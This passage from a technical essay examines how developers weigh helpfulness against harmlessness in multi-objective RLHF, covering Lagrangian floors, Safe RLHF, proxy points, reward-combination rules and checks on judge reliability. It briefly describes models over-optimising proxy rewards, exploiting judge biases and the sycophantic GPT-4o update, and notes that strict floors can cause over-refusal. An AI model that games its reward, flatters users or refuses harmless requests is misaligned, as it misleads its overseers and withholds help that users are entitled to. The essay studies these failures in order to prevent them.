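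The mixture of A and C requires a multiplier of exactly 1, because the two responses tie only at that value. That multiplier weights the objectives equally, so every other mixture of A and C ties too, including a model that always answers A and falls below the floor. Csaba Szepesvári's *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020), a blog post on constrained decision problems, shows that this can happen whenever the best solution is random. Finding the right multiplier and then training with it as a fixed weight is therefore not enough to guarantee that the model meets the floor.

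The penalty for moving away from the reference model removes the tie. The table shows the best model for each of three floors on the average when the optimisation strength on helpfulness is λ = 10.

| Floor on average harmlessness | Multiplier | Equivalent weights | A | B | C | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.69 | (0.59, 0.41) | 79% | 12% | 9% | 0.79 |
| 0.4 | 0.85 | (0.54, 0.46) | 63% | 15% | 22% | 0.69 |
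| 0.5 | 0.96 | (0.51, 0.49) | 48% | 16% | 36% | 0.58 |

Between the first row and the last, the weight on harmlessness rises by only 0.08, while harmlessness goes from 0.3 to 0.5. A developer would therefore have trouble reaching a particular level by guessing weights. But fixed weights could produce every model in the table, given the right λ, so a floor on the average is another way of choosing weights and makes no new behaviour possible. A floor on every response can select B, which no weighted sum does.

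The difference matters a lot for safety, because an average floor lets refusals to some people offset dangerous answers to others, although a refusal doesn't undo the harm of the instructions. An average floor is also easy to get around. If the model answers A 71% of the time, someone who asks twice has a 92% chance of getting full instructions at least once. Szepesvári adds in the post that random behaviour is hard to justify in many applications because it raises questions of accountability and explanation.

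A model can meet a floor that looks strict and still answer dangerous prompts badly if the floor applies to an average over all prompts. Suppose that 90% of prompts are innocent and their answers score 1.0 for harmlessness, while the model's answers to the dangerous prompts are all as bad as A. The average is 0.92, so the model passes a floor of 0.9. A developer who uses average floors should at least set a separate one for dangerous prompts.

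### Safe RLHF

Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) made the best-known use of a minimum level in language-model training in *Safe RLHF*. They measured harmfulness with a reward they called a cost, where lower is better, so their minimum level of harmlessness is a maximum cost. They originally wanted every response to have a cost of zero or less, but they judged this hard to guarantee with reinforcement learning. They constrained the average cost instead, with an adjustable margin.

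The zero point of a Bradley–Terry reward is arbitrary, so Dai and colleagues used extra labels to give a cost of zero a meaning. Annotators compared pairs of responses and also marked each response as safe or harmful, where safe meant it posed no risk in any of 14 categories. The cost model's training loss had one term for the comparisons and another that penalised scores on the wrong side of zero, so adding a constant to every cost would put some responses on the wrong side.

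The researchers applied the method three times to Alpaca-7B, an early open model. On the evaluation prompts, annotators judged 53.08% of the original model's responses harmful, compared with 2.45% of the final model's. They also rated the final model more helpful. These improvements can't all be attributed to the constraint, because each round also added new preference data, and the later rounds added prompts written to provoke harmful answers.

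A more direct test compared the learned multiplier with seven fixed weights on cost, from 0.01 to 100. Weights of 0.5 or less and of 5 or more over-optimised one objective at the expense of the other. Weights of 1 and 2 did better, but GPT-4 still rated the resulting models below those from Safe RLHF, which needed no search for a weight. In theory, some fixed weight should match the final multiplier's result, so the advantage must come either from adjusting the weight during training or from the seven trials having missed that fixed weight.

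Later work has tried to make the constraint stricter. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) argues that Safe RLHF doesn't formally guarantee that the trained model meets its constraint, and builds a version meant to guarantee this with high probability. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) mentions another method that constrains the whole distribution of costs, not just the average. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024) considers responses individually and defines a response as safe only if its own cost is at most zero.

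A developer can enforce a floor on individual responses by penalising only the shortfall, so that very safe responses earn no credit to offset dangerous ones. With a floor of 0.4, A falls short by 0.2 and the other two responses don't fall short. If the penalty is K times the shortfall, A scores 0.9 − 0.2K, which is less than B's 0.5 whenever K is above 2. The developer only needs a K that is large enough, not an exact value. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) also proposes a fixed penalty in place of Safe RLHF's changing multiplier.

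### Stopping a reward before it misleads

A target level can also protect against proxy over-optimisation. In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2024) define a reward's *proxy point* as the level beyond which raising the reward makes the model worse. They looked for these points in GPT-2, trained to continue everyday conversations. One reward measured how closely the wording matched a reference reply, and the other whether the reply had the same intent, such as asking a question. They used an average of other automatic text measures in place of human ratings.

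When the researchers trained on one reward at a time, the ratings rose until the reward reached a certain value, called its proxy point, and then fell. They fitted a surface to the ratings as a function of both rewards, and its highest point was not at the two separate proxy points. When two rewards are correlated, training on one also changes the other, so a developer can't find a safe limit for each reward alone and assume that it holds for the combination.

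Their best method kept the model as close as possible to the reference model while requiring each reward to equal its proxy point. Each reward had a multiplier that could range from −1 to 1. A positive multiplier pushed the reward up towards its proxy point, and a negative one pushed it back down after it overshot. A minimum level can't do this because it doesn't limit how far a reward rises.

This method beat fixed weights even though both had ten preliminary runs, used to find the proxy points for this method and the weights for the other. It was also more stable when training ran three times as long. A weight that works for a short run may push a reward past its useful range in a longer one, whereas a target level stays the same however long training runs. But targets 10% too low or too high gave worse results.

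Moskovitz and colleagues point out that the standard theory guarantees convergence only for the average of the models seen during training, not for the final one. In the lock example, a multiplier slightly below 1 favours A and one slightly above 1 favours C, so a weakly restrained model could swing between the two and stop at either. Their method also needs some access to the true measure of quality, and they tested it with only two rewards. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) later adapted the method to a reward model based on a language model and used the most conservative of several estimated proxy points.

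### Calculating weights from target levels

Adjusting a multiplier during training takes a full training run. Wang, Le and colleagues (2025), in *MAP*, short for Multi-Human-Value Alignment Palette, calculate the weights beforehand. The developer states a minimum average level cᵢ for every objective, and the method looks for the model closest to the reference model that reaches all of them. The solution is the earlier formula for π*, with a multiplier μᵢ in place of each product λ · wᵢ, so the target levels determine both the weights and the optimisation strength. To find the μᵢ, the method maximises

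μ₁c₁ + … + μₙcₙ − log Z(μ),

where Z(μ) is the average of exp(μ₁r₁ + … + μₙrₙ) over responses from the reference model. This function is concave and has only one variable per objective. The researchers estimated it from about 2,000 sampled responses, without training a language model.

The lock example, with a reference model that gives each response a probability of one third, has three kinds of outcome:

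| Target levels | Multipliers | Result |
|---|---|---|
| (0.50, 0.50) | (0, 0) | The reference model already averages 0.53 on both, so nothing changes |
| (0.54, 0.54) | (6.9, 6.9) | Equal weights with λ = 13.9, giving A 40%, B 20% and C 40% |
| (0.60, 0.60) | Grow without limit | Impossible, because no response's rewards sum to more than 1.1 |

The last row is the most useful to a developer. Fixed weights always produce some model, even if the developer wants levels that no model of that kind can reach. Wang and colleagues found that OPT-1.3B, a small open model, could not raise its averages for humour, helpfulness and harmlessness to the 80th percentile of its existing scores, while the larger Llama2-7B-chat could.

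Percentiles are convenient for setting minimum levels because they don't depend on a reward's zero point or scale. But a response at the 80th percentile of a dangerous model's harmlessness scores may still be dangerous. *Multi-Objective Preference Optimization* (2025) instead sets a minimum probability that the new model's response wins a comparison on an objective, and shows that, under its assumptions, this is equivalent to setting a minimum reward.

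With targets at the 70th percentile, the calculated multipliers on humour, helpfulness and harmlessness were 12.77, 1.53 and 1.69, so humour had about 80% of the total weight. Hardly anyone would have chosen these weights by hand. They probably reflect how little the humour scores vary rather than how much humour matters.

Reaching the targets is harder than calculating the weights. The next table shows OPT-1.3B's average scores for the same targets. The developer had also asked for coherence to stay at its original level.

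| Method | Humour | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.07 | −1.47 | 0.25 | 0.43 |
| Choosing among sampled responses | 2.49 | −1.29 | 0.66 | 0.45 |
| Fine-tuning | 2.17 | −2.28 | 0.97 | 0.10 |

Choosing among samples improved every objective, but fine-tuning made the model less helpful and much less coherent, even though the calculation had found the targets feasible. The calculation applies to the ideal model given by the formula, which fine-tuning may not come close to. In a separate test with random targets that all required more helpfulness and more harmlessness, both average rewards improved in 55% of results with sampling and 52% with fine-tuning, compared with 21% and 35% for random weights.

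### Good enough while the model writes

Developers can also apply thresholds during decoding. *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) presents SITAlign, which maximises a primary objective while keeping the others above set levels, without fine-tuning the model. The paper calls this *satisficing*, or accepting results that are good enough, and argues that people handle trade-offs similarly. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* also leaves the model frozen and trades off reward against cost during decoding. With either method, developers can change a threshold without retraining.

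*Bounded Rationality for LLMs* leaves open whether satisficing reduces proxy over-optimisation. Satisficing can help with the objectives that have thresholds, since raising them past the threshold earns no reward, but the primary objective has no such limit. Response D, the list of mostly useless ways to force a lock, has a measured helpfulness of 1.0, a true helpfulness of 0.1 and a harmlessness of 0.1. With an average floor of 0.4 on harmlessness, a mixture of D and C reaches a measured helpfulness of 0.70, the same as the mixture of A and C. The true helpfulness of the D and C mixture is only 0.14, but the floor does not favour the more useful mixture of A and C over it.

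### Replacing the sum

A developer can instead replace the weighted sum with a different rule for combining rewards. *What Broke & Why* explains a weakness of the sum for agents that look up information. Each part of the reward is added independently, so a model can earn points for citing sources or avoiding repeated steps even if its answer is wrong. Those points are often easier to earn than the points for a correct answer. One remedy is the length reward described earlier, which is given only for correct answers.

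The table applies six rules to the lock example. The switch and the veto both use the helpfulness score if harmlessness is at least 0.4. Below 0.4, the switch uses the harmlessness score and the veto gives zero. The last column shows how often a model trained on each score with λ = 10 would give full instructions.

| Rule | A | B | C | Share of A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equally weighted sum | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 38.4% |
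| Average of square roots | 0.698 | 0.707 | 0.698 | 32.3% |
| Product | 0.18 | 0.25 | 0.18 | 24.9% |
| Lower of the two rewards | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 4.5% |
| Switch | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 4.5% |
| Veto | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.6% |

Every rule except the sum ranks B first, but by very different margins. The square root is concave, so each extra point of a reward counts for less than the one before. Going from 0.2 to 0.5 adds slightly more than going from 0.5 to 0.9, so B ranks first by a narrow margin. Logarithms are more strongly concave, and adding the logarithms of two rewards ranks responses in the same order as multiplying the rewards. For any of these rules to rank B first, the developer has to apply it to each response before averaging. If averaging comes first, the average rewards of an even mixture of A and C have a product of 0.30, more than B's 0.25.

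A plain product weights the rewards equally, even though no weights appear in it. The general form is h^w · s^(1−w), where h and s are now one response's rewards, and the plain product corresponds to w = 0.5. B wins for any w between 0.39 and 0.61, so a moderate error in w does not change the winner here, whereas the weighted sum switches from C to A at w = 0.5.

Multiplying rewards has other problems. Adding 1 to both rewards changes the three products to 2.28, 2.25 and 2.28, so B loses, and two negative rewards multiply to a positive score. Bradley–Terry rewards therefore need a meaningful zero before they are multiplied. Even on a scale from 0 to 1, a useless refusal with rewards of (0, 1) and dangerous instructions with rewards of (1, 0) both get zero, so a developer who considers the instructions far worse needs a different rule.

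The switch has a similar fault because it compares one reward model's scores with another's. If C's helpfulness were 0.1 instead of 0.2, the switch would rank the dangerous answer (A) above the near-refusal (C), while the veto would still rank A last.

Song, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?*, used a veto to train an agent that practises conversations with a simulated dementia patient. They argue that no amount of progress on a care task should make up for a safety failure. A separate language model checks each conversation for violations, such as coercing a patient who is becoming more upset. A safe conversation keeps its advantage, calculated from five ranked rewards. An unsafe one gets a fixed negative advantage, whatever else it achieved. Song and colleagues say this value is lower than the advantage of any safe conversation in the group. With their settings,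 the five rewards can sum to as little as −5, so the claim holds only if the fixed advantage is below −5.

None of these rules forbids anything completely. Even with the veto, the model in the table gives full instructions 0.6% of the time, because the reference model often gives them. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) suggests blocking unacceptable actions outright, since an agent can offset a large negative reward with larger rewards later. But people then have to know which actions lead to unacceptable outcomes, and they may need help working that out.

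### The level is unknown too

Floors do not solve the problem of unknown weights, because someone still has to choose a floor, such as 0.4, and a different floor can give a different model. When the floor applies to every response, any value above 0.2 and up to 0.5 selects B, so the developer has plenty of room for error. At 0.51, however, only the near-refusal meets the floor, so setting floors a little higher "to be safe" can cause over-refusal.

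Measurement errors make this worse. The cost models in Safe RLHF sorted responses into safe and harmful with 96% accuracy in the first round but only about 85% in the next two. A strict rule based on the later models would misjudge roughly one response in seven. A developer could raise the minimum safety level to catch more harmful responses, but this would also reject more harmless ones, so the developer would again be trading helpfulness against safety.

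Floors also give no credit for improvement above the minimum. With a floor of 0.4 on harmlessness, a model that scores 0.70 on helpfulness and 0.41 on harmlessness ranks above one that scores 0.69 and 0.90, although most people would give up 0.01 of helpfulness for that much more harmlessness. A small positive weight on harmlessness above the floor would fix this, and its exact value would matter less than it would without the floor.

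Still, a floor is often easier to justify than a weight. The developer can explain it to someone who has never seen a reward model, test whether the system meets it, and raise it after an incident. A floor suits objectives with a recognisable point below which results are unacceptable, as safety often has and friendliness usually doesn't. The developer can then use the multiplier to check the choice of floor. If μ has risen to 20, each extra 0.01 of harmlessness lowers helpfulness by 0.2, and the developer should ask whether the floor justifies that loss or whether the reward model is wrong.

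## Testing whether the weighting has failed

Whether a developer uses weights, a worst-case rule or a floor, training may still optimize some objectives too much and others too little. An evaluator can look for this with seven checks, which require the trained model, the reference model and prompts not used in training.

| Check | Sign of failure |
|---|---|
| 1. Compare the model with the reference model on each objective separately | One objective falls while the weighted total rises |
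| 2. Find the objective on which each response does worst | The averages hold steady, but more responses fail on one objective |
| 3. Raise and lower each weight, then train or decode again | A small change transforms the behaviour, or a large one does nothing |
| 4. Score the responses with judges that took no part in training | The training rewards rise, but the new judges' scores don't |
| 5. Measure qualities that have no reward | One of them gets worse |
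| 6. Test changes together as well as singly | The combination does harm that no single change did |
| 7. Break the results down by user group and type of prompt | One group or type of prompt loses while the average improves |

### An audit of the lock example

The helpfulness and harmlessness rewards were (0.9, 0.2) for full instructions (A), (0.5, 0.5) for the middle answer (B) and (0.2, 0.9) for a near-refusal (C). The table compares the reference model, which gives each answer a third of the time, with two models trained at λ = 10. The win rate is the chance that a model's response is more harmless than one from the reference model, counting a tie as half a win.

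| Measure | Reference model | Trained at (0.5, 0.5) | Trained at (0.7, 0.3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total at the training weights | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.65 |
| Average helpfulness | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.82 |
| Average harmlessness | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.27 |
| Win rate on harmlessness | 50% | 50% | 24% |
| Responses below 0.4 on either objective | 67% | 77% | 88% |
| Full instructions | 33% | 38% | 83% |

In the last column, the total rises by 0.12 while harmlessness falls by half. Helpfulness gains 0.28, which adds 0.20 to the total at a weight of 0.7. Harmlessness loses 0.26, which subtracts only 0.08 at a weight of 0.3.

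The model trained at equal weights passes the first check because both averages rise slightly. It fails the second because training moved probability from B to the two extreme answers, so more responses now do badly on one objective.

The same thing happens in real training. *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* reports that a small Qwen model learned to shorten its programs from 73 tokens to 19, while the share that passed their tests fell from 0.565 to 0.424. On a news task, summaries shrank from 44 tokens to about 4. They became more faithful to the article, but their coverage of it fell from 0.241 to 0.054.

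Comparing only the start and end of training can miss a decline. On mathematics problems, one model's accuracy peaked at 0.50 and then fell to 0.36, which was still 0.34 higher than at the start. The paper therefore counts an objective as failing if it falls from its peak by more than the noise and by more than 15% of its range while another objective improves. By this rule, 19 of 30 runs on these problems failed, and accuracy was the objective that fell in all 19.

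Like worst-case optimisation, the second check needs care with Bradley–Terry rewards, because their zero point is arbitrary. *Poolwise* adds that the zero point can differ from prompt to prompt. The worst-case win rate used by Son and colleagues has this weakness when it relies on reward models. It's safer to count how often a response loses to the reference model's response on each objective, or to use ratings with a fixed meaning.

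### How many prompts are enough

A win rate is an estimate from a limited number of prompts. If the true rate is p and the n prompts are independent, its standard error is

√(p(1 − p)/n).

With 1,024 prompts and a win rate near 50%, the standard error is √(0.25/1,024) = 0.0156, or about 1.6 percentage points. The 95% margin of error is about twice that, or 3.1 points, so a win rate of 52% is compatible with no improvement. Reducing the margin to one point takes about 9,600 prompts.

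The difference between two such win rates has a standard error of 2.2 points if the results are independent. Testing both models on the same prompts usually reduces this error, because only the prompts on which their outcomes differ add uncertainty. If the outcomes differ on a fraction d of the n prompts, the standard error is about √(d/n), which is 1.4 points when d is 20%.

To show with 95% confidence that a model gives dangerous instructions in fewer than one answer in a thousand, an evaluator needs to test about 3,000 relevant prompts and find no failures.

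These formulas account only for the random choice of test prompts, but training results also vary by chance. In the mathematics experiments, three runs with the same weights had an average accuracy of 0.359 and a standard deviation of 0.050. A five-point difference between two weightings, each trained once, could therefore easily be due to chance.

### Moving the weights

How much a change in weights shifts behaviour depends on λ. In the lock example, the weights start out equal. Moving 0.1 of the weight from harmlessness to helpfulness raises the share of full instructions from 38% to 65% at λ = 10, but only from 34% to 36% at λ = 1.

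Retraining with each weight raised and then lowered takes two training runs per objective. Using the new weights to choose again among stored responses takes much less compute and gives a rough idea of the effect. A developer who used floors can raise and lower those instead.

If changing a weight doesn't change behaviour, the weight may not be taking effect, as in the experiments where changing the length weight had little influence. It's also possible that the objectives don't conflict. Lee and colleagues checked this by having pairs of reward models rank responses from a model optimised for neither objective. In summarisation, the two reward models agreed on about 44% of response pairs, close to the 50% expected by chance. Agreement near 100% would suggest the two rewards measure the same thing. In one of these tests, a steerable model gave nearly identical responses at all weights, which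 Lee and colleagues attribute to the lack of a trade-off.

An evaluator can also predict some failures before training. *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* proves that a small training step changes an objective in proportion to the covariance between its reward and the weighted total. The covariance is negative if responses with high totals tend to do badly on that objective. In the lock example, harmlessness has a variance of 0.082 under the reference model and a covariance of −0.081 with helpfulness. At weights of (0.7, 0.3), its covariance with the total is

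0.7 × (−0.081) + 0.3 × 0.082 = −0.032,

so harmlessness will start to fall. In a test of instruction following, helpfulness had a negative covariance on 42% of prompts and ended slightly below its starting value. But the check missed the collapse in summary coverage, where the covariance was negative on only 1.9% of prompts. The rule describes a single step, and the covariances change as the model does.

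When an objective declines, training on it alone helps to identify the cause. A Qwen model finished with an accuracy of 0.535 when trained only for accuracy, and 0.359 when also trained for clarity and conciseness, so most of the decline came from combining the objectives. Other weights might not have fixed it, because most of the weighting methods in the study failed on this model. On a newer model, most of the methods improved all three objectives.

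### Judges that took no part in training

*Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) warns that a model optimised against a language-model judge may learn to exploit the judge's biases, a form of proxy over-optimisation. A new judge can expose this only if it makes different mistakes from the first. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compares language-model judges with a cheaper alternative, which its subtitle describes as "wrong in the same places", so evaluators also need some human ratings.

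High agreement with people doesn't guarantee a good judge. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges, including leading models from early 2026. On one benchmark, Claude Opus 4.6 agreed with people 84.8% of the time, but its κ was only 0.49. This measure is

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance),

so 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Chance is probably not the whole explanation for the gap, because the 84.8% leaves out comparisons that people called a tie. With two equally common verdicts, 85% agreement would give a κ of 0.70.

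A model can also be consistent and still be biased. Qwen 3 8B had a test–retest reliability above 0.95, but it chose the response in one of the two positions about 69% of the time. Swapping the responses would reveal this bias, but repeating the same question would not. Claude Opus 4.6 chose each position almost equally often, within half a percentage point of 50%.

Judges also differ in how strict they are. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 language models score 977 Brazilian student essays on a 1,000-point scale. Their average scores differed by up to 219 points, although their correlations with human scores were all between 0.47 and 0.56. Moving from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to Sonnet 4.6 lowered scores by 133 points. An evaluator who scored the reference model with the old version and the trained model with the new one could mistake the stricter scoring for a decline in quality.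 Marking essays differs from judging a chatbot, but *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) reports similar problems when models judge whether answers are accurate. A more detailed prompt lowered leniency by 28.9 percentage points, and switching models changed it by up to 56.1 points.

A small set of human labels can correct some of these errors. Suppose a judge marks 6% of responses as harmful. On responses that people have labelled, it catches 90% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 4% of the safe ones. If the true rate of harm is h, then 0.90h + 0.04(1 − h) = 0.06, so h is 2.3%. But if the judge wrongly flags 5% of all safe responses, rather than the 4% measured on the small sample, h is only 1.2%. *Noisy but Valid* presents a statistical test that allows for this uncertainty when checking whether a failure rate is below a safety threshold.

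### When several scores reflect one impression

Reporting each objective separately helps little if the judge can't tell them apart. In *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025) asked four judges to score responses for correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style. Most pairs of criteria had correlations above 0.93. Some of this correlation could be real, since a stronger model may be better in several ways at once. But an earlier analysis of 12,000 GPT-4o judgments, in *Style Outweighs Substance* (2024), also found that a single underlying factor explained much of the variation in correctness, completeness and style.

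Evaluators can reduce this problem, known as a halo effect, by asking about each criterion in a separate call. In Sunkavalli's test on six of the cheaper judges, this cut the typical leftover correlation between criteria from 0.31 to 0.16. Feuer and colleagues found that separate calls changed the scores a lot but barely changed the ranking of models, so this fix may not change which model looks best. Using one reward model for two objectives can also blur them. Tanwar and Atanasova (2026) found in *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models* that models trained on both objectives often did worse than models trained on one.

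Overall verdicts are a poor substitute for separate scores. In tests by Feuer and colleagues, the five scores explained 74% of the variation in GPT-4o-mini's verdicts but only about 10% for DeepSeek-R1-32B without its reasoning mode. Converting the verdicts to chess-style Elo ratings produced a smooth ranking that hid this inconsistency. All four judges tested are now old, so evaluators should repeat the analysis on current ones instead of relying on these figures.

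A judge's reliability also varies by objective. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) reviews 13 studies in which the correlation between judges and experts ranged from 0.40 to 0.94. GPT-4o's correlation was only 0.48 on five subjective aspects of safety in counselling. *Play Favorites* (2025) found higher correlations on the qualities that human annotators agreed about. A low correlation can therefore mean that people disagree about the objective or that the judge measures it badly.

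Another weakness of safety scores is that judges sometimes refuse to give them. *JudgeSense* (2026) describes a judge that declined a quarter of the items in one test, while another declined none. Leaving out the refused items is risky because they may be the most dangerous. If a model wins 60% of the three quarters that a judge answered, its true win rate could be anywhere from 45% to 70%. Verdicts also go missing for technical reasons. In *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026), about 24% of one judge's verdicts were unreadable until the researchers forced it to use a fixed format.

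### Unrewarded qualities and combined changes

The GPT-4o update shows why the fifth and sixth checks matter, since OpenAI had no evaluation for sycophancy and had found each change beneficial by itself. An evaluator can start by testing qualities that training often damages, such as accuracy, candour and willingness to answer harmless questions. People who don't know the list of objectives should also compare the old and new models and describe any differences, which may reveal a problem nobody thought to measure.

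A benchmark's name is weak evidence of what it measures. In *Measuring what Matters* (2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks and found common flaws that undermine claims about qualities such as safety. Before relying on a sycophancy test, for example, an evaluator should read some of the responses that passed.

The lock example shows how a change can look harmless until another is added. The table starts from equal weights and λ = 10.

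| Change | Average harmlessness |
|---|---|
| None | 0.54 |
| Raise λ to 50 | 0.55 |
| Move the weights to (0.6, 0.4) | 0.37 |
| Both | 0.20 |

Raising λ improves harmlessness slightly at equal weights but makes it much worse at the new ones. Testing every combination of five changes would take 32 models. A smaller plan needs 12: the original model, five with one change each, one with all five changes, and five that each leave out one change.

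### User groups and types of prompt

Small groups give uncertain results. With 50 prompts, a win rate near 50% has a margin of error of about 14 points. Testing many groups also produces false alarms. If nothing is wrong and an evaluator tests 20 independent groups at the usual 5% level, there is a 64% chance that at least one will appear to have a problem. An evaluator should repeat the test on new prompts before acting on an apparent problem.

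A difference between groups can also come from the judge. *When Noise Fabricates Bias* (2026) finds that judges change some verdicts when the text departs from edited standard English. With informal or colloquial wording, a Llama judge changed about 12% of its verdicts, while a GPT judge changed about 2%. A model could therefore seem to serve informal writers less well than it does.

Evaluators might describe a user to a judge and ask which response that person would prefer. *EVALUESTEER* (Ghate, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested how well this works. It combined 18 sets of values from the World Values Survey, an international opinion survey, with 16 sets of style preferences to create 288 user profiles. GPT-4o wrote pairs of responses that differed in values, style or both. Four general language models and two trained reward models then tried to pick the response in each pair that suited the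 user.

The best model was right about 75% of the time with the full profile, which had about 200 statements about values and four about style. With only the relevant statements, accuracy was above 99%, partly because Ghate and colleagues kept only conversations in which GPT-4.1 chose correctly when given those statements. The gap still suggests that the models had trouble finding what mattered in a long profile.

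When one response matched the user's values and the other matched the user's preferred style, the models favoured style by 33 percentage points on average, unless told which to put first. A judge could therefore report that a model serves religious users well just because it writes in a style they like. Without a user profile, the models favoured secular values, and most favoured longer answers. Norman and colleagues found almost no length bias, but they looked at ordinary responses, while Ghate and colleagues rewrote the same content in different styles.

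The profiles and responses in EVALUESTEER are synthetic, and newer judges may do better. Even so, an evaluator who uses simulated users should give the judge only the relevant preferences, specify which ones take priority, and check a sample of its choices with real members of the group.

### Deciding whether the trade-off is acceptable

The audit of the lock example can measure how much harmlessness the model lost as it became more helpful, but not whether the tradeoff was a good one. A hobbyist lockpicker and a landlord worried about burglary could accept every number in the table and still disagree about whether the weighting had failed.

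Someone therefore has to decide what counts as failure, preferably before seeing the results. A developer could state, for example, that harmlessness must not fall below the reference model's level for any type of prompt. Setting the limit afterwards makes it easy to choose one that the model already meets.

Who should decide depends on whom the trade-off affects. Users can judge trade-offs that mainly affect themselves, such as length against detail. Experts can say how dangerous an answer about drug doses is, but their expertise doesn't determine how much danger is worth accepting for a more useful answer. When the risk falls on other people, as with lock-picking instructions, those people should have a say through consultation, an independent panel or the law. The developer remains responsible for the model but has a commercial interest in the decision, which is a good reason to publish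 the separate results for each objective and let outsiders challenge the decision.
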